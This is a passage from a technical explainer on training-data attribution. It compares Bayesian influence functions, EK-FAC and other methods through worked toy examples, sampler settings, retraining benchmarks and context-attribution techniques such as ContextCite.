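Giordano and Broderick prove a version of this result for the ordinary posterior. Their proof requires that the number of parameters stay fixed as the data grow, that the losses be smooth, and that the expected log-likelihood have a single maximum and curve downward from it in every direction. These are roughly the conditions for a regular model. Lau and colleagues call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the predictions respond to the weights, is positive definite everywhere.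 A model that fails either condition is singular.

Neural networks are singular, so the proof does not apply to them. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge this about their expansion, which they offer as a way of relating the Bayesian and classical influence functions. They describe the Bayesian function as a generalisation of the classical one, which is fair for regular models. For a network, the description does not establish whether the additional terms make the scores more accurate or just different.

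The expansion also assumes that the checkpoint is a minimum. Suppose training in the example stops at $w=1.5$ and we localise there with strength 3. The local posterior is centred on 1.75, halfway between the checkpoint and the optimum, and the influence on the query loss is $-1.23$, whereas the damped classical formula evaluated at 1.5 gives $-1.46$. The Bayesian definition works at any point in training, which Kreer and colleagues count as an advantage, but away from a minimum the score describes weights that have already moved some way towards lower loss.

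### A minimum with no curvature

The two functions differ most where the loss is very flat. Consider a model that multiplies two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and a single training example for which the product should be 0. Its loss is

$$\ell(w) = \tfrac12 (w_1 w_2)^2.$$

At the origin, the gradient and every entry of the Hessian are zero. The classical influence of the example on its own loss is therefore undefined without damping and zero for any positive damping $\lambda$. But the example does constrain the weights, since either can be large only if the other is small.

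Under the local posterior with $\gamma=1$, the example's average loss is 0.142 and the variance of that loss is 0.086, so the example's influence on its own loss is $-0.086$. The negative sign means that giving the example more weight lowers its average loss, as expected.

The value depends heavily on $\gamma$, however. It is $-0.027$ at strength 2 and $-0.31$ at strength 0.1. We can't remove the localising term if the prior is flat, because the loss is zero along both axes and the posterior would have infinite total mass. In a regular model with plenty of data, almost any moderate $\gamma$ would give the same answer, but in a singular model $\gamma$ is part of the definition of what we are measuring.

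### Sampling with noisy gradient steps

The integrals above have exact solutions only because the examples are small. For a real network, Kreer and colleagues estimate the covariances with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which turns gradient descent into a sampler by adding random noise to each step.

1. Start at the checkpoint, $w = w^*$.
2. Run the model on every training example and query of interest, and record the losses.
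3. Pick a random mini-batch $B$ of $m$ training examples and compute the gradients of their losses.
4. Update the weights:
$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\frac{n\kappa}{m}\sum_{k\in B}\nabla\ell_k(w) + \gamma(w-w^*)\Big) + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\epsilon I)$$
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $T$ sets of recorded losses, after discarding an initial stretch called the burn-in if necessary.
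6. Return to $w^*$ and run further chains with fresh random noise.
7. Pool the records, compute the covariance between each training example's loss and each query's loss, and reverse the sign.

The gradients pull the weights towards low loss, the term with $\gamma$ pulls them back to the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them from settling. In step 4, $\epsilon$ is the step size, $n$ is the number of training examples and $\kappa$ is the inverse temperature. Kreer and colleagues write the inverse temperature as $\beta$, which would clash with the symbol for the importance weights. Their algorithm ends with the covariance, so anyone who uses it has to reverse the sign to match their definition.

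The method never stores or inverts a matrix the size of the model. But step 2 runs the model on every candidate training example at every draw, which restricts the method to modest amounts of text. In their conference slides, Kreer and colleagues put the current limits at 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters.

### What the settings change

The step size $\epsilon$ affects accuracy in two opposing ways, which we can calculate for the three-point example, where the true posterior variance is 0.333. The first two columns of results show the variance the sampler would settle at when each gradient uses either all three points or one point chosen at random. The last column shows roughly how many independent draws would estimate that variance as accurately as 1,000 successive draws, when each gradient uses all three points.

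| Step size | Variance, all three points | Variance, one random point | Independent draws per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.334 | 0.337 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.336 | 0.371 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.739 | 161 |
| 1 | 1.333 | 15.333 | 600 |

Large steps overshoot, and mini-batches add noise beyond what is intended. Small steps avoid both errors, but they make successive draws nearly identical. With a step size of 0.1 and a mini-batch of one random point, the sampler's estimate of the influence of the point 5 on $w$ would be more than double the true value. The error would be easy to spot in this example because the true variance is known, but nobody knows it for a network.

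The inverse temperature $\kappa$ multiplies the total loss. The ordinary posterior has $\kappa=1$, and smaller values spread the distribution out. Kreer and colleagues argue that the number of training examples, $n$, may not be the right measure of how tightly training constrains the weights, so they tune the product $n\kappa$ as a single number, using values from 10 to 2,000. When $\kappa$ is not 1, the derivative is $-\kappa$ times the covariance, but the extra factor of $\kappa$ is the same for every example, so it does not affect their ranking.

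The temperature changes what the score is sensitive to. In the three-point example without localisation, the influence on the query loss is $-(2 + 1/(18\kappa))$. Lowering $\kappa$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the curvature term from 0.056 to 0.556, so the result depends more on the wider shape of the loss and less on the slopes at the checkpoint. Kreer and colleagues compare this to changing the resolution. They suspect that a difference in resolution explains why, for a picture of a lemon in an image classifier, pictures of oranges were helpful according to their scores but harmful according to EK-FAC. At a coarse resolution, any fruit might help the model recognise fruit, while at a finer one, oranges might make lemons harder to identify. They haven't tested this explanation by varying the temperature.

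To first order, the local score matches a classical influence with damping of $\gamma/\kappa$, so halving the inverse temperature doubles the damping, as does doubling the localisation strength. Measured against the average loss instead of the total, the damping is $\gamma/(n\kappa)$. In Kreer and colleagues' settings, this ratio ranges from 3.5 for their main language-model figure to 100 for their image examples. If $\gamma$ is very large, the curvature of the loss has little effect and the ranking approaches that of a plain dot product of gradients. If $\gamma$ is too small, the chain can drift to weights largely unrelated to the checkpoint.

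A chain can also leave the region where it started because its steps are too large. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes chains that started at a relatively high-loss critical point and moved into a region of lower loss. This produced negative estimates of the local learning coefficient, the quantity that Lau and colleagues designed their sampler to measure. Smaller steps reduced the problem, but the chains then needed more steps. In an influence calculation, the same movement could create covariances that mostly reflect the difference between two regions of weights rather than the variation within either one.

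Pooling several chains can cause a similar problem. Suppose the average loss on a training example differs by 0.2 between two chains of equal length, the average loss on a query differs by 0.4, and the two losses are unrelated within each chain. The pooled covariance is still 0.02. A missing burn-in has a similar effect, because almost all losses rise together as a chain moves away from a minimum. Running more chains makes these problems easier to notice but does not remove them.

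Using too few draws adds noise, which matters most when we are searching for the top-ranked examples. With 50 independent draws, the estimated correlation between two unrelated losses would typically differ from zero by about 0.14. Among 1,000 unrelated training examples, the highest correlation would probably exceed 0.4, and we could easily mistake that example for an important source.

In practice, researchers choose these settings by trial and error. For the local learning coefficient, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) tries a grid of step sizes and temperatures and looks for a plateau where the estimate no longer depends on the step size. It then runs eight chains of 4,000 steps and discards the first 2,500 steps of each. A plateau is evidence that the step size is suitable, but it can't settle the choice of $\gamma$ or $\kappa$, because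 these change the distribution being sampled. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous way to choose those two yet.

### Why there is no guarantee of convergence

For ordinary statistical models, theorems show that SGLD approaches the right distribution. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, reviewed these theorems and found that they rely on assumptions that singular models are likely to break. Many require a limit on how fast the gradient can change as the weights change, and others restrict its growth differently.

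The loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2)^2$ violates the usual condition. Where both weights equal $a$, each component of its gradient is $a^3$, so doubling the weights makes the gradient eight times as large. With $\gamma=1$, $\kappa=1$ and a step size of 0.1, a chain that reaches $a=7$ moves to about $-10.5$, 48 and $-5{,}450$ in the next three steps, ignoring the noise. Each step points toward the origin but overshoots it by more than the last.

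Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a proof that the exact-gradient version of the sampler diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly with the weights. They show that the condition for well-behaved sampling fails for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices. With $N$ layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$. The two-weight example is the smallest case, with two layers and degree 4.

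These results concern the whole space of weights, and a local sampler may never reach the region where it would overshoot. In the example, overshooting begins only when both weights are above about 6.2, whereas the local posterior puts nearly all of its probability much closer to the origin. A short chain would probably give a sensible answer, but this is unproven, and Hitchcock and Hoogland list the success of local sampling as an open theoretical problem. They note that proofs for a bounded space of weights would not resolve it, because in practice nothing confines the sampler to such a space.

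Hitchcock and Hoogland tested how accurately five samplers estimate the local learning coefficient. The volume of weights whose loss is within a small tolerance of the minimum shrinks as a power of that tolerance, up to a logarithmic factor, and the coefficient is the exponent. Researchers can compute it exactly for deep linear networks, so the test compared the samplers' estimates with exact values on such networks, with up to about 100 million parameters. Plain SGLD was accurate on average at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of its runs diverged at those same step sizes. It consistently underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate minima.

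RMSProp-SGLD, which adapts each weight's step to the typical size of its gradient, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Its failures were also easier to notice. When the steps were too large in a small transformer, it returned invalid numbers, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate. Kreer and colleagues also report better results from preconditioned samplers of this kind.

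The benchmark offers some support for local sampling in very flat landscapes, but only indirect support for influence scores. The local learning coefficient depends on the average of the total loss, while an influence score depends on the covariance between two individual losses. A sampler could estimate the average well and still get many of the covariances wrong. Deep linear networks are also much simpler than language models, for which there are no exact values to compare with.

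### Scores for single tokens

Because token losses add up, we can split the influence of a text into parts. If $\ell_{i,s}$ is the loss on token $s$ of training text $i$, and $\ell_{j,r}$ is the loss on token $r$ of query $j$, Kreer and colleagues define the per-token influence as

$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,s;\,j,r) = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_{i,s},\, \ell_{j,r}).$$

Adding up these scores over all pairs of tokens gives the influence of the whole text on the whole query. Two texts with 150 scored tokens each have 22,500 pairs, but scoring them all requires no extra runs of the model because one forward pass produces the loss on every token. Grosse and colleagues' EK-FAC scores for single tokens measure the influence of a training token on the entire query. Summing a training token's Bayesian scores over the query's tokens gives the equivalent.

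A per-token score describes the token only as a prediction target. Raising the token's importance weight makes training put more emphasis on predicting it, but the token still serves as context for later tokens. Deleting the word from the training text would remove both the target and the context, so a per-token score doesn't estimate the effect of deletion.

Raw covariances tend to be larger in magnitude for tokens whose losses vary a lot. To correct for this, Kreer and colleagues also divide the covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses, which turns it into a correlation between $-1$ and 1. The normalised influence is minus this correlation. In the earlier example with four settings of the weights, the covariance of 0.055 becomes a correlation of 0.96. If every loss on the training example were ten times as large, the covariance would rise to 0.55 but the correlation would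 stay the same.

Normalising the covariance makes it easier to see which tokens are related, but it discards the size of the effect. A token that the model predicts with near certainty might have a loss that barely varies but could still correlate strongly with a query's loss, even though giving the token more weight would hardly change the query's loss. The raw covariance is therefore the relevant quantity for estimating the effect of a change in the training data.

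Kreer and colleagues computed the correlations for Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on texts from the Pile. They used five chains of 1,000 draws and varied only the weights of the attention layers. The strongest correlations linked words to their translations ("She" and the French "elle"), alternate spellings ("3" and "three"), and synonyms or related words ("objectives" with "goals" and "motives"). Other examples grouped countries, years, numbers and words with the same grammatical role.

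These relationships are notable because the calculation uses only losses, with no information about what words mean. The model probably predicts "She" and "elle" using some of the same weights, so disturbing those weights affects both predictions. The results do not show that the model learned to predict one word from texts containing the other. The evidence consists of selected examples, without a count of how often the top-ranked token was a translation or a synonym. A simpler measure, such as the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two words, might find many of the same pairs.

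The results were much less clear for whole texts. Kreer and colleagues took a query from Grosse and colleagues in which an AI assistant describes its objective function, and ranked 400 training sequences by their influence on the reply. The top sequences were hard to interpret under both their method and EK-FAC. The highest Bayesian scores came largely from overlapping tokens, much as in Grosse and colleagues' smallest model. For example, full stops matched full stops, "service" matched "services" and "serving", and "myself" matched "my". Kreer and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too small, or that 400 sequences may have been too few to include a good match.

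## Do influence scores predict what retraining does?

An influence score predicts how a model would respond to different training data, so we can test it by changing the data, retraining the model and comparing the result with the prediction. Removing one example at a time is slow and unreliable. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the leave-one-out effect is highly sensitive to randomness in training. Researchers often remove many examples at once instead and summarise the results with the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

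### The linear datamodeling score

Computing the LDS for one query takes four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for example 100 subsets that each contain half of it.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its loss on the query.
3. Add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset to predict how its loss will compare with the others.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted and by actual loss, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

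If $\tau_{q,i}$ is the influence of example $i$ on query $q$, and $F_q(S)$ is the loss after training on subset $S$, then

$$\mathrm{LDS}_q = \rho_s\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\tau_{q,i},\; F_q(S)\Big),$$

where $\rho_s$ is Spearman's rank correlation across the subsets. It equals 1 if the two orders match, $-1$ if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The reported score is usually an average over many queries.

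Suppose four training examples, A, B, C and D, have influences of $-0.30$, $-0.20$, $-0.05$ and $+0.10$ on a query's loss. The table shows four subsets, with invented losses.

| Subset | Sum of influences | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.50 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 |
| B, C | −0.25 | 2 | 1.40 | 3 |
| A, D | −0.20 | 3 | 1.25 | 2 |
| C, D | +0.05 | 4 | 1.90 | 4 |

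The predictions put the middle two subsets in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.8.

The LDS compares only the order of predicted and actual losses, so influence scores can be the wrong size and still get a perfect LDS. In the earlier example with the data 0, 1 and 5, the classical influence function predicts query losses of 4.00 after training on the pair (0, 1), 1.33 for (0, 5) and 0.67 for (1, 5). The actual losses are 6.13, 1.13 and 0.50. The LDS is 1, although the first prediction is about a third too low.

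The LDS also tests only sums of individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two training outcomes can depend on the training subset in different ways and still give each example the same individual score. For example, if two documents state the same fact and either is enough to teach it, removing one has no effect but removing both does. Both documents would have leave-one-out scores of zero, as they would if neither mattered.

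Random variation in retraining lowers the LDS even when the influence scores are correct. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore defines the target as the expected loss over this randomness and derives a correction for the noise. If random seeds cause half of the variance in the retrained losses, a perfect prediction of the expected losses would have a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with the results of single runs. Averaging four runs per subset would raise the correlation to 0.89.

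The formula Kreer and colleagues give for the LDS swaps the roles of subsets and queries. For each retrained model, it correlates the rankings of the queries by predicted and actual loss, then averages the correlations over the models. Some queries have a high loss whatever subset a model was trained on, so a method could score well by identifying difficult queries instead of tracing the effects of data. The formula still allows comparisons between methods in the same experiment, but its values may not be comparable with those in other papers.

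### Retraining an image classifier

Kreer and colleagues' main retraining test used ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They set aside 2,500 training images to warm up the optimiser and used all 10,000 test images as queries. They chose attribution sets of various sizes from the remaining 47,500 training images, then trained 100 new models on random subsets containing 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the attribution set.

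They compared the Bayesian influence function (BIF) with EK-FAC and two other baselines, GradSim and TRAK. GradSim is the plain dot product of gradients. TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections and then corrects for curvature in the compressed space. Averaging over several checkpoints can improve TRAK, but every method here used only one, so the test may understate TRAK's performance.

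Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole experiment five times. The BIF and EK-FAC consistently scored higher than TRAK and GradSim. The BIF was slightly ahead of EK-FAC on smaller attribution sets, and EK-FAC was slightly ahead on larger ones, though within the margin of error. Their 2025 poster, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution*, reported that EK-FAC scaled better with the amount of data in retraining tests. The 2026 revision reports the same pattern but a smaller difference, so "roughly equal" is a fair summary for this image classifier.

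The BIF's lead on small datasets could come from its sensitivity to the wider shape of the loss, but Kreer and colleagues say they can't rule out errors in EK-FAC's matrix approximation. The retraining method may also matter. The original checkpoint was trained for eight passes through the data, while the retrained models had one. With the listed batch size of 1,024, a subset of 475 images would fit in a single batch, so the model would get about one update after the warm-up. Predicting the effect of one update is much easier than predicting the result of a full training run.

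The scores varied substantially across the five repetitions, although the BIF, EK-FAC and GradSim mostly rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues suggest that the LDS may be an unreliable measure, or that influence functions in general may fail to capture the effects of individual examples. Agreement between the BIF and EK-FAC is weak evidence that either is right, because both could miss the same effects.

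### Fine-tuning a language model

The BIF did worse in Kreer and colleagues' only retraining test on a language model. They fine-tuned 100 copies of a partly trained checkpoint of Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. Each copy trained on a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences of 1,024 tokens each. Another 256 sequences served as queries.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
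| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

If the standard deviations describe the spread over the 100 fine-tuned models, the standard error of each score is about 0.01, and the BIF trails by too much for chance to explain. The comparison also favored the BIF, because 0.110 was its best result in a wide search over sampler settings. But all three scores are low, and EK-FAC's curvature correction added little to the plain dot product.

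Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampling and expect better samplers to close it, which is plausible. Their settings give a damping ratio $\gamma/(n\kappa)$ of 62.5. With damping that strong, an exactly computed BIF should rank examples much like GradSim, except along very steep directions. The estimated BIF scored only about half as high as GradSim, which suggests that the estimated covariances were inaccurate. The gap may also arise because their sampler generally varied only the attention weights of language models, while fine-tuning changed all the weights. Neither explanation has been tested by rerunning the experiment with a better sampler or with every weight free to vary.

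### Time and memory

EK-FAC spends much of its compute on fitting its matrices once, while the BIF spends its compute on running the model at every draw.

| | BIF | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Tuning the sampler | Fitting two matrices per layer, with a cost that grows as the cube of the layer's width |
| Scoring | Draws × (training examples + queries) | Training examples × queries |
| Extra memory | One loss per example per draw | Two square matrices per layer |

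These formulas leave out constant factors, and these can determine which method is faster. With all 47,500 training images and 10,000 queries, the BIF's 400 draws would take 23 million forward passes, while EK-FAC would have to score 475 million training–query pairs. But EK-FAC was about five times faster in the image experiments, partly because fitting it to such a small network takes little time. It can also process many queries together.

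The speed ranking reversed for large language models. Kreer and colleagues timed the BIF and EK-FAC on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 400 training sequences, 18 queries and 2,000 draws. For the largest models, the BIF was about 100 times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. Most of the time difference came from fitting EK-FAC on a million sequences. The fitted matrices for the 2.8-billion-parameter model took up 41 GiB of disk, but anyone who saved them could reuse them for later queries, so the BIF's advantage would shrink as the number of queries grew.

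The timing comparison, in which the BIF was fastest, did not measure accuracy because retraining models of this size would have taken too much compute. The BIF's score was lowest in the one language-model test that did check its predictions. The BIF also needs suitable sampler settings, and Kreer and colleagues warn that finding them could take longer than the calculation itself. They found that EK-FAC worked well with its default settings.

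Kreer and colleagues give limits of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens for the BIF, far below the scale of current pretraining. They report that TrackStar, a method based on compressed gradients, has scored 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. However, TrackStar needs a lot of storage, up to 87 terabytes for an index of one large web corpus. For now, the BIF seems best suited to a small set of candidate texts, especially for comparing individual tokens.

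### Finding the examples that taught a property

The LDS tests predictions for random subsets, but many users want to know which examples taught the model something specific. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with their paired training runs, one including the examples that carry a given property and one excluding them. They used GPT-2-style models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical, such as the choice of reflexive pronoun in "The boy hurt himself". The others were facts from BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 relations between pairs of entities.

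For each query that only the model trained on the whole corpus got right, they ranked about 5 million training sentences by influence on the correct sentence minus influence on an incorrect alternative. They measured influence with GradSim, K-FAC and TrackStar, but not the BIF, and used BM25, a standard keyword search formula, as the baseline. They then counted how many of the top ten sentences contained the property.

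On the largest corpus, the best influence methods found the right kind of sentence 86% of the time for quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars". They reached at most 51% for two other grammatical properties and 30% for reflexive pronouns. Keyword search scored 100% on reflexives, probably because the correct and incorrect sentences differ in a single word, and it matched the best influence method on one other property. Among the influence methods, K-FAC did best on all four properties and GradSim was the weakest overall.

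Facts were harder to trace. The best precision was 35% for a model trained on mixed public-domain text and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. In K-FAC's top-ten results for the Wikipedia model, only 19% of sentences mentioned both entities in a fact, and 66% mentioned just one. Some results were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to their normalisation of the gradients, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short sentence.

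These low numbers may partly reflect the test's definition of success. To make the model lose a fact, Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that mentioned both entities and, for less common entities, sentences that mentioned only one. But they counted a retrieved sentence as correct only if it mentioned both. Some of the apparent errors could therefore be sentences whose removal helped erase the fact. Similarly, a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Retraining with only these indirect examples removed would show whether their influence scores were accurate.

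The results also show how hard it is to isolate a fact in training data. Filtering reduced the Wikipedia model's accuracy on well-supported facts by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. The model lost 261 of the roughly 660 facts it had learned but must have gained about 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing an answer from the corpus can help the model answer other questions correctly. For example, a model that never sees "Warsaw" can't wrongly give it as the capital of the Czech Republic, so it may answer "Prague" instead. They trained with only one seed, so it is unclear how many of these gains and losses were random.

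### Exact derivatives and short training windows

Unrolled differentiation computes exact derivatives, so it avoids the approximations behind EK-FAC and the BIF. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that the derivatives from one such method, MAGIC, almost perfectly predict the effect of removing data when retraining repeats the same random choices. But each query requires a separate backward pass through the whole training run, which takes about as much compute as training itself. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes by combining queries and estimating each query's scores from the combinations.

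*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel et al., 2026) tested MAGIC on language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came as worked examples, isolated facts, verbal procedures and code. The training problems required multiplying and then adding, and the 200 test problems required the reverse order.

Exact differentiation failed over a full training run. In the three-point example, each training step multiplied the accumulated derivative by 0.7, so the effect of earlier steps faded. In the 86-million-parameter model, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as the calculation moved backward through training. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to more than $10^{50}$. The largest standard 32-bit floating-point number is about $10^{38}$, so 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the derivative made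 every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another. Each result came from 12 retrained subsets, so neither differs reliably from zero.

Over short stretches of training, the scores were much more accurate. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the 152-million-parameter model, continued training each for 100 steps and scored only the data in those steps. They repeated each continuation 48 times, leaving out a random 1% of the text blocks each time. The median LDS was 0.99 for three of the checkpoints and 0.86 for the other, which was saved when the model had just started to solve the test problems. A plain dot product of gradients had an LDS of at most 0.21 where they tried it.

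Accuracy fell quickly as the windows got longer. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, the LDS ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 at 100 steps, then dropped to 0.28 at 200 and $-0.08$ at 400. An exact derivative describes only the effect of a very small change in the data, and longer training gives runs on slightly different data more time to diverge.

### Rankings that change with the seed

The high scores over short windows apply to one particular training run, and knowing that a block helped in one run gives almost no information about whether it would help in another. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks under a different batch size or optimiser, the rankings had correlations between $-0.01$ and 0.09. Rankings from different seeds agreed no better, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as they would by chance.

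A score that applies only to one training run may be exactly what a developer needs to explain why a particular checkpoint from that run behaves as it does, but it is nearly useless for choosing which documents to include in the next run. The BIF averages over many settings of the weights, but this doesn't remove the limitation, because the local posterior stays close to one checkpoint and a new seed may lead to a distant one.

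Patterns across groups of data were more stable. Worked examples and isolated facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the corpus, and similarly overrepresented among the most harmful 5%. This held across seeds and training settings. The helpful and harmful effects nearly cancelled, so the average score for each group was close to zero.

Lee and colleagues removed one format at a time and trained for eight passes through the remaining data, with three seeds for each format. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletion. Removing the isolated facts lowered the result to 126, and removing either of the other formats had a smaller effect. The near-zero average scores did not predict the complete loss of the skill. Ranking the formats by their share of the most helpful blocks did give the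 correct order for the effects of the four deletions, but a random ranking would be correct one time in 24.

### Predicting an effect without explaining it

Even a perfect LDS would show only that the scores predict how the loss changes with the training data. The LDS is calculated without looking inside the network, so two networks that compute an answer in different ways could get the same LDS. Kreer and colleagues list as an open question what the BIF can reveal about a model's internal structure.

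The deletion experiment shows why this matters even when we have the actual retraining result. Worked examples were the only training data written in the format of the test. Without them, the model may have failed to learn how to carry the result of one operation into the next, or how to set out an answer. Either failure would produce a score of zero out of 200. Lee and colleagues found that format strongly affects how well these models perform. Some solved up to 99% of a set of problems in symbols or simple verbal steps, but none solved more than 2% of the same problems in ordinary English.

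## Scores for how much an output depends on its context

Testing how much an output depends on the prompt requires no retraining. The basic context-sensitivity score compares two runs of the same model, with and without one item in the context:

$$s_i = \log p_w(y \mid c) - \log p_w(y \mid c_{-i})$$

Here $y$ is the output, $c$ is the full context and $c_{-i}$ is the context without item $i$, which could be a token, a sentence or a document. The score equals the rise in the loss on $y$ when we remove the item. Removing an item with a score of 0.69 halves the probability of the output, and a negative score means the item made the output less likely. The sign convention is the opposite of the one for influence on a query's loss, where helpful training examples have negative values.

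The model computes the probability of the original response given the shortened prompt, rather than writing a new response. To score a single statement within a response, Cohen-Wang and colleagues also keep the part of the response that comes before it. This can hide the statement's dependence on the prompt. For example, if the response has already named a city, the model can copy the name from there when the statement mentions the city again.

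### One prompt and several ways to remove a sentence

Suppose a prompt contains "The conference is in the capital of Poland. The capital of Poland is London. Lunch is at noon." and then asks which city the conference is in. The model outputs "London", which had a probability of 0.60. Deleting the sentence about lunch leaves this probability unchanged, so the lunch sentence scores zero. The table gives invented results for five changes to the sentence about London.

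| Change | Probability of "London" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence | 0.010 | 4.09 |
| Mask the model's attention to it | 0.012 | 3.91 |
| Replace "London" in it with "Warsaw" | 0.002 | 5.70 |
| Replace "London" in it with "Paris" | 0.005 | 4.79 |
| Reword it as "Poland's capital city is London" | 0.590 | 0.02 |

Deletion moves later words to earlier positions, which can have a small effect of its own. Masking avoids this shift. In the version Liaw and colleagues use, every attention head in every layer multiplies the masked token's share of attention by a number between 1 and 0, then rescales the shares so they add up to 1. At 0, the result is exactly what the model would compute if the token were absent and all the others kept their positions. The mask has to cover every layer because otherwise later tokens could pick up the masked token's information in one layer and pass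 it on in the next.

A replacement score combines two effects, because swapping in "Warsaw" removes a reason to answer "London" and adds a reason to answer something else. Rewording the sentence tests whether the output depends on the exact phrasing, and here it doesn't. Deciding whether to leave a document out of a prompt requires the deletion score, and finding out whether the model would have followed a different claim requires a replacement.

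We could also average over replacements. If the last three rows are equally likely, "London" has an average probability of 0.199, which gives a score of 1.10. Averaging the three scores instead gives 3.50. The gap is large because the reworded sentence contributes nearly all of the average probability but very little of the average score. Both averages also depend on which replacements we allow, so a score of this kind means little without a list of them.

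### Leave-one-out and its shortcuts

The direct method deletes each item in turn. It needs only the probability the model assigns to a fixed response, not access to the weights, and it gives the exact score $s_i$ for every item. For 50 sentences, it takes 51 runs, including one with the full context. Doubling the length of the context doubles the number of runs and roughly doubles the length of each, so the compute grows with the square of the length.

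*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) approximates these scores with less compute. The speed-ups in the table follow from the paper's formulas for a context of 50 equally long sentences in 10 paragraphs and a target model with 70 billion parameters. The right-hand column gives the paper's 2024 measurements of Llama models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages.

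| Shortcut | Speed-up | Agreement with the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the computation for the text before the deleted sentence | 2 | Same scores, apart from rounding |
| Delete whole paragraphs first, then score the sentences in the top two | 4.5 | Correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores |
| Score everything with a model of 8 billion parameters | 8.8 | Correlation of 0.94 |
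| Pick ten sentences with the smaller model, then score them with the target | 6.6 | The ten include 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores |

The first shortcut works because a transformer's internal state at each token depends only on the text up to that point, so deleting a sentence doesn't change the states before it. In practice, it gave a speed-up of about 1.6 times. Liu and colleagues also combined the shortcuts and reached speed-ups of more than 300-fold. Scoring a response then took about a thirtieth of the time it took to generate it.

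A smaller model is a risky substitute when the two models have memorised different facts. In the conference example, a large model might have memorised that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and output "London" only when given the false sentence, while a small model might output "London" without it. The correlation on HotpotQA was 0.88 even with a model of 1 billion parameters, but these questions come with the text needed to answer them, so differences in memorised knowledge may matter less there than elsewhere.

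Liu and colleagues also compared their rankings with sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. Making the ranking 300 times faster lowered its precision by only 10%. The speed-up is useful for finding evidence, but the comparison doesn't show what the large model relied on, since a model can reach the right answer without using the sentences that a person would.

### Random deletions and a linear fit

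Leave-one-out scores for individual sentences don't always add up to the effect of removing those sentences together. The next table completes the conference example with invented probabilities of "London" for every combination of the two sentences that matter.

| | With the London sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| With the conference sentence | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Without it | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The London sentence scores 4.09 and the conference sentence 1.10, for a total of 5.19, but deleting both lowers the log-probability by only 3.00. The conference sentence makes "London" more likely if the prompt includes the claim that London is Poland's capital, but less likely otherwise, because it then suggests Warsaw as the answer.

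ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, summarises many such combinations with one number per sentence:

1. Draw random subsets of the sentences, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. Run the model on each subset and record the probability $p$ of the original response.
3. Convert each probability to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
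4. Fit a linear model that predicts this value from the sentences present, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights.

The fitted weights are the scores. The penalty, known as the lasso, sets many of them to exactly zero, so the method can estimate more weights than there are runs, provided that only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have taken 99.

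In tests from 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that few sentences in the context mattered to most statements. They counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. For 95% of statements, at most 11 sentences were relevant when the model summarized news and at most 6 when it answered questions, even though some contexts had hundreds.

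Fitting the linear model to all four combinations in the table, without the penalty, gives the London sentence a weight of 3.55 and the conference sentence 0.34. On the same scale, their leave-one-out scores are 5.00 and 1.79. The weights are lower because they average over contexts in which the other sentence is often missing. They measure a sentence's effect on the output across many shortened prompts, and the actual prompt is not typical of them.

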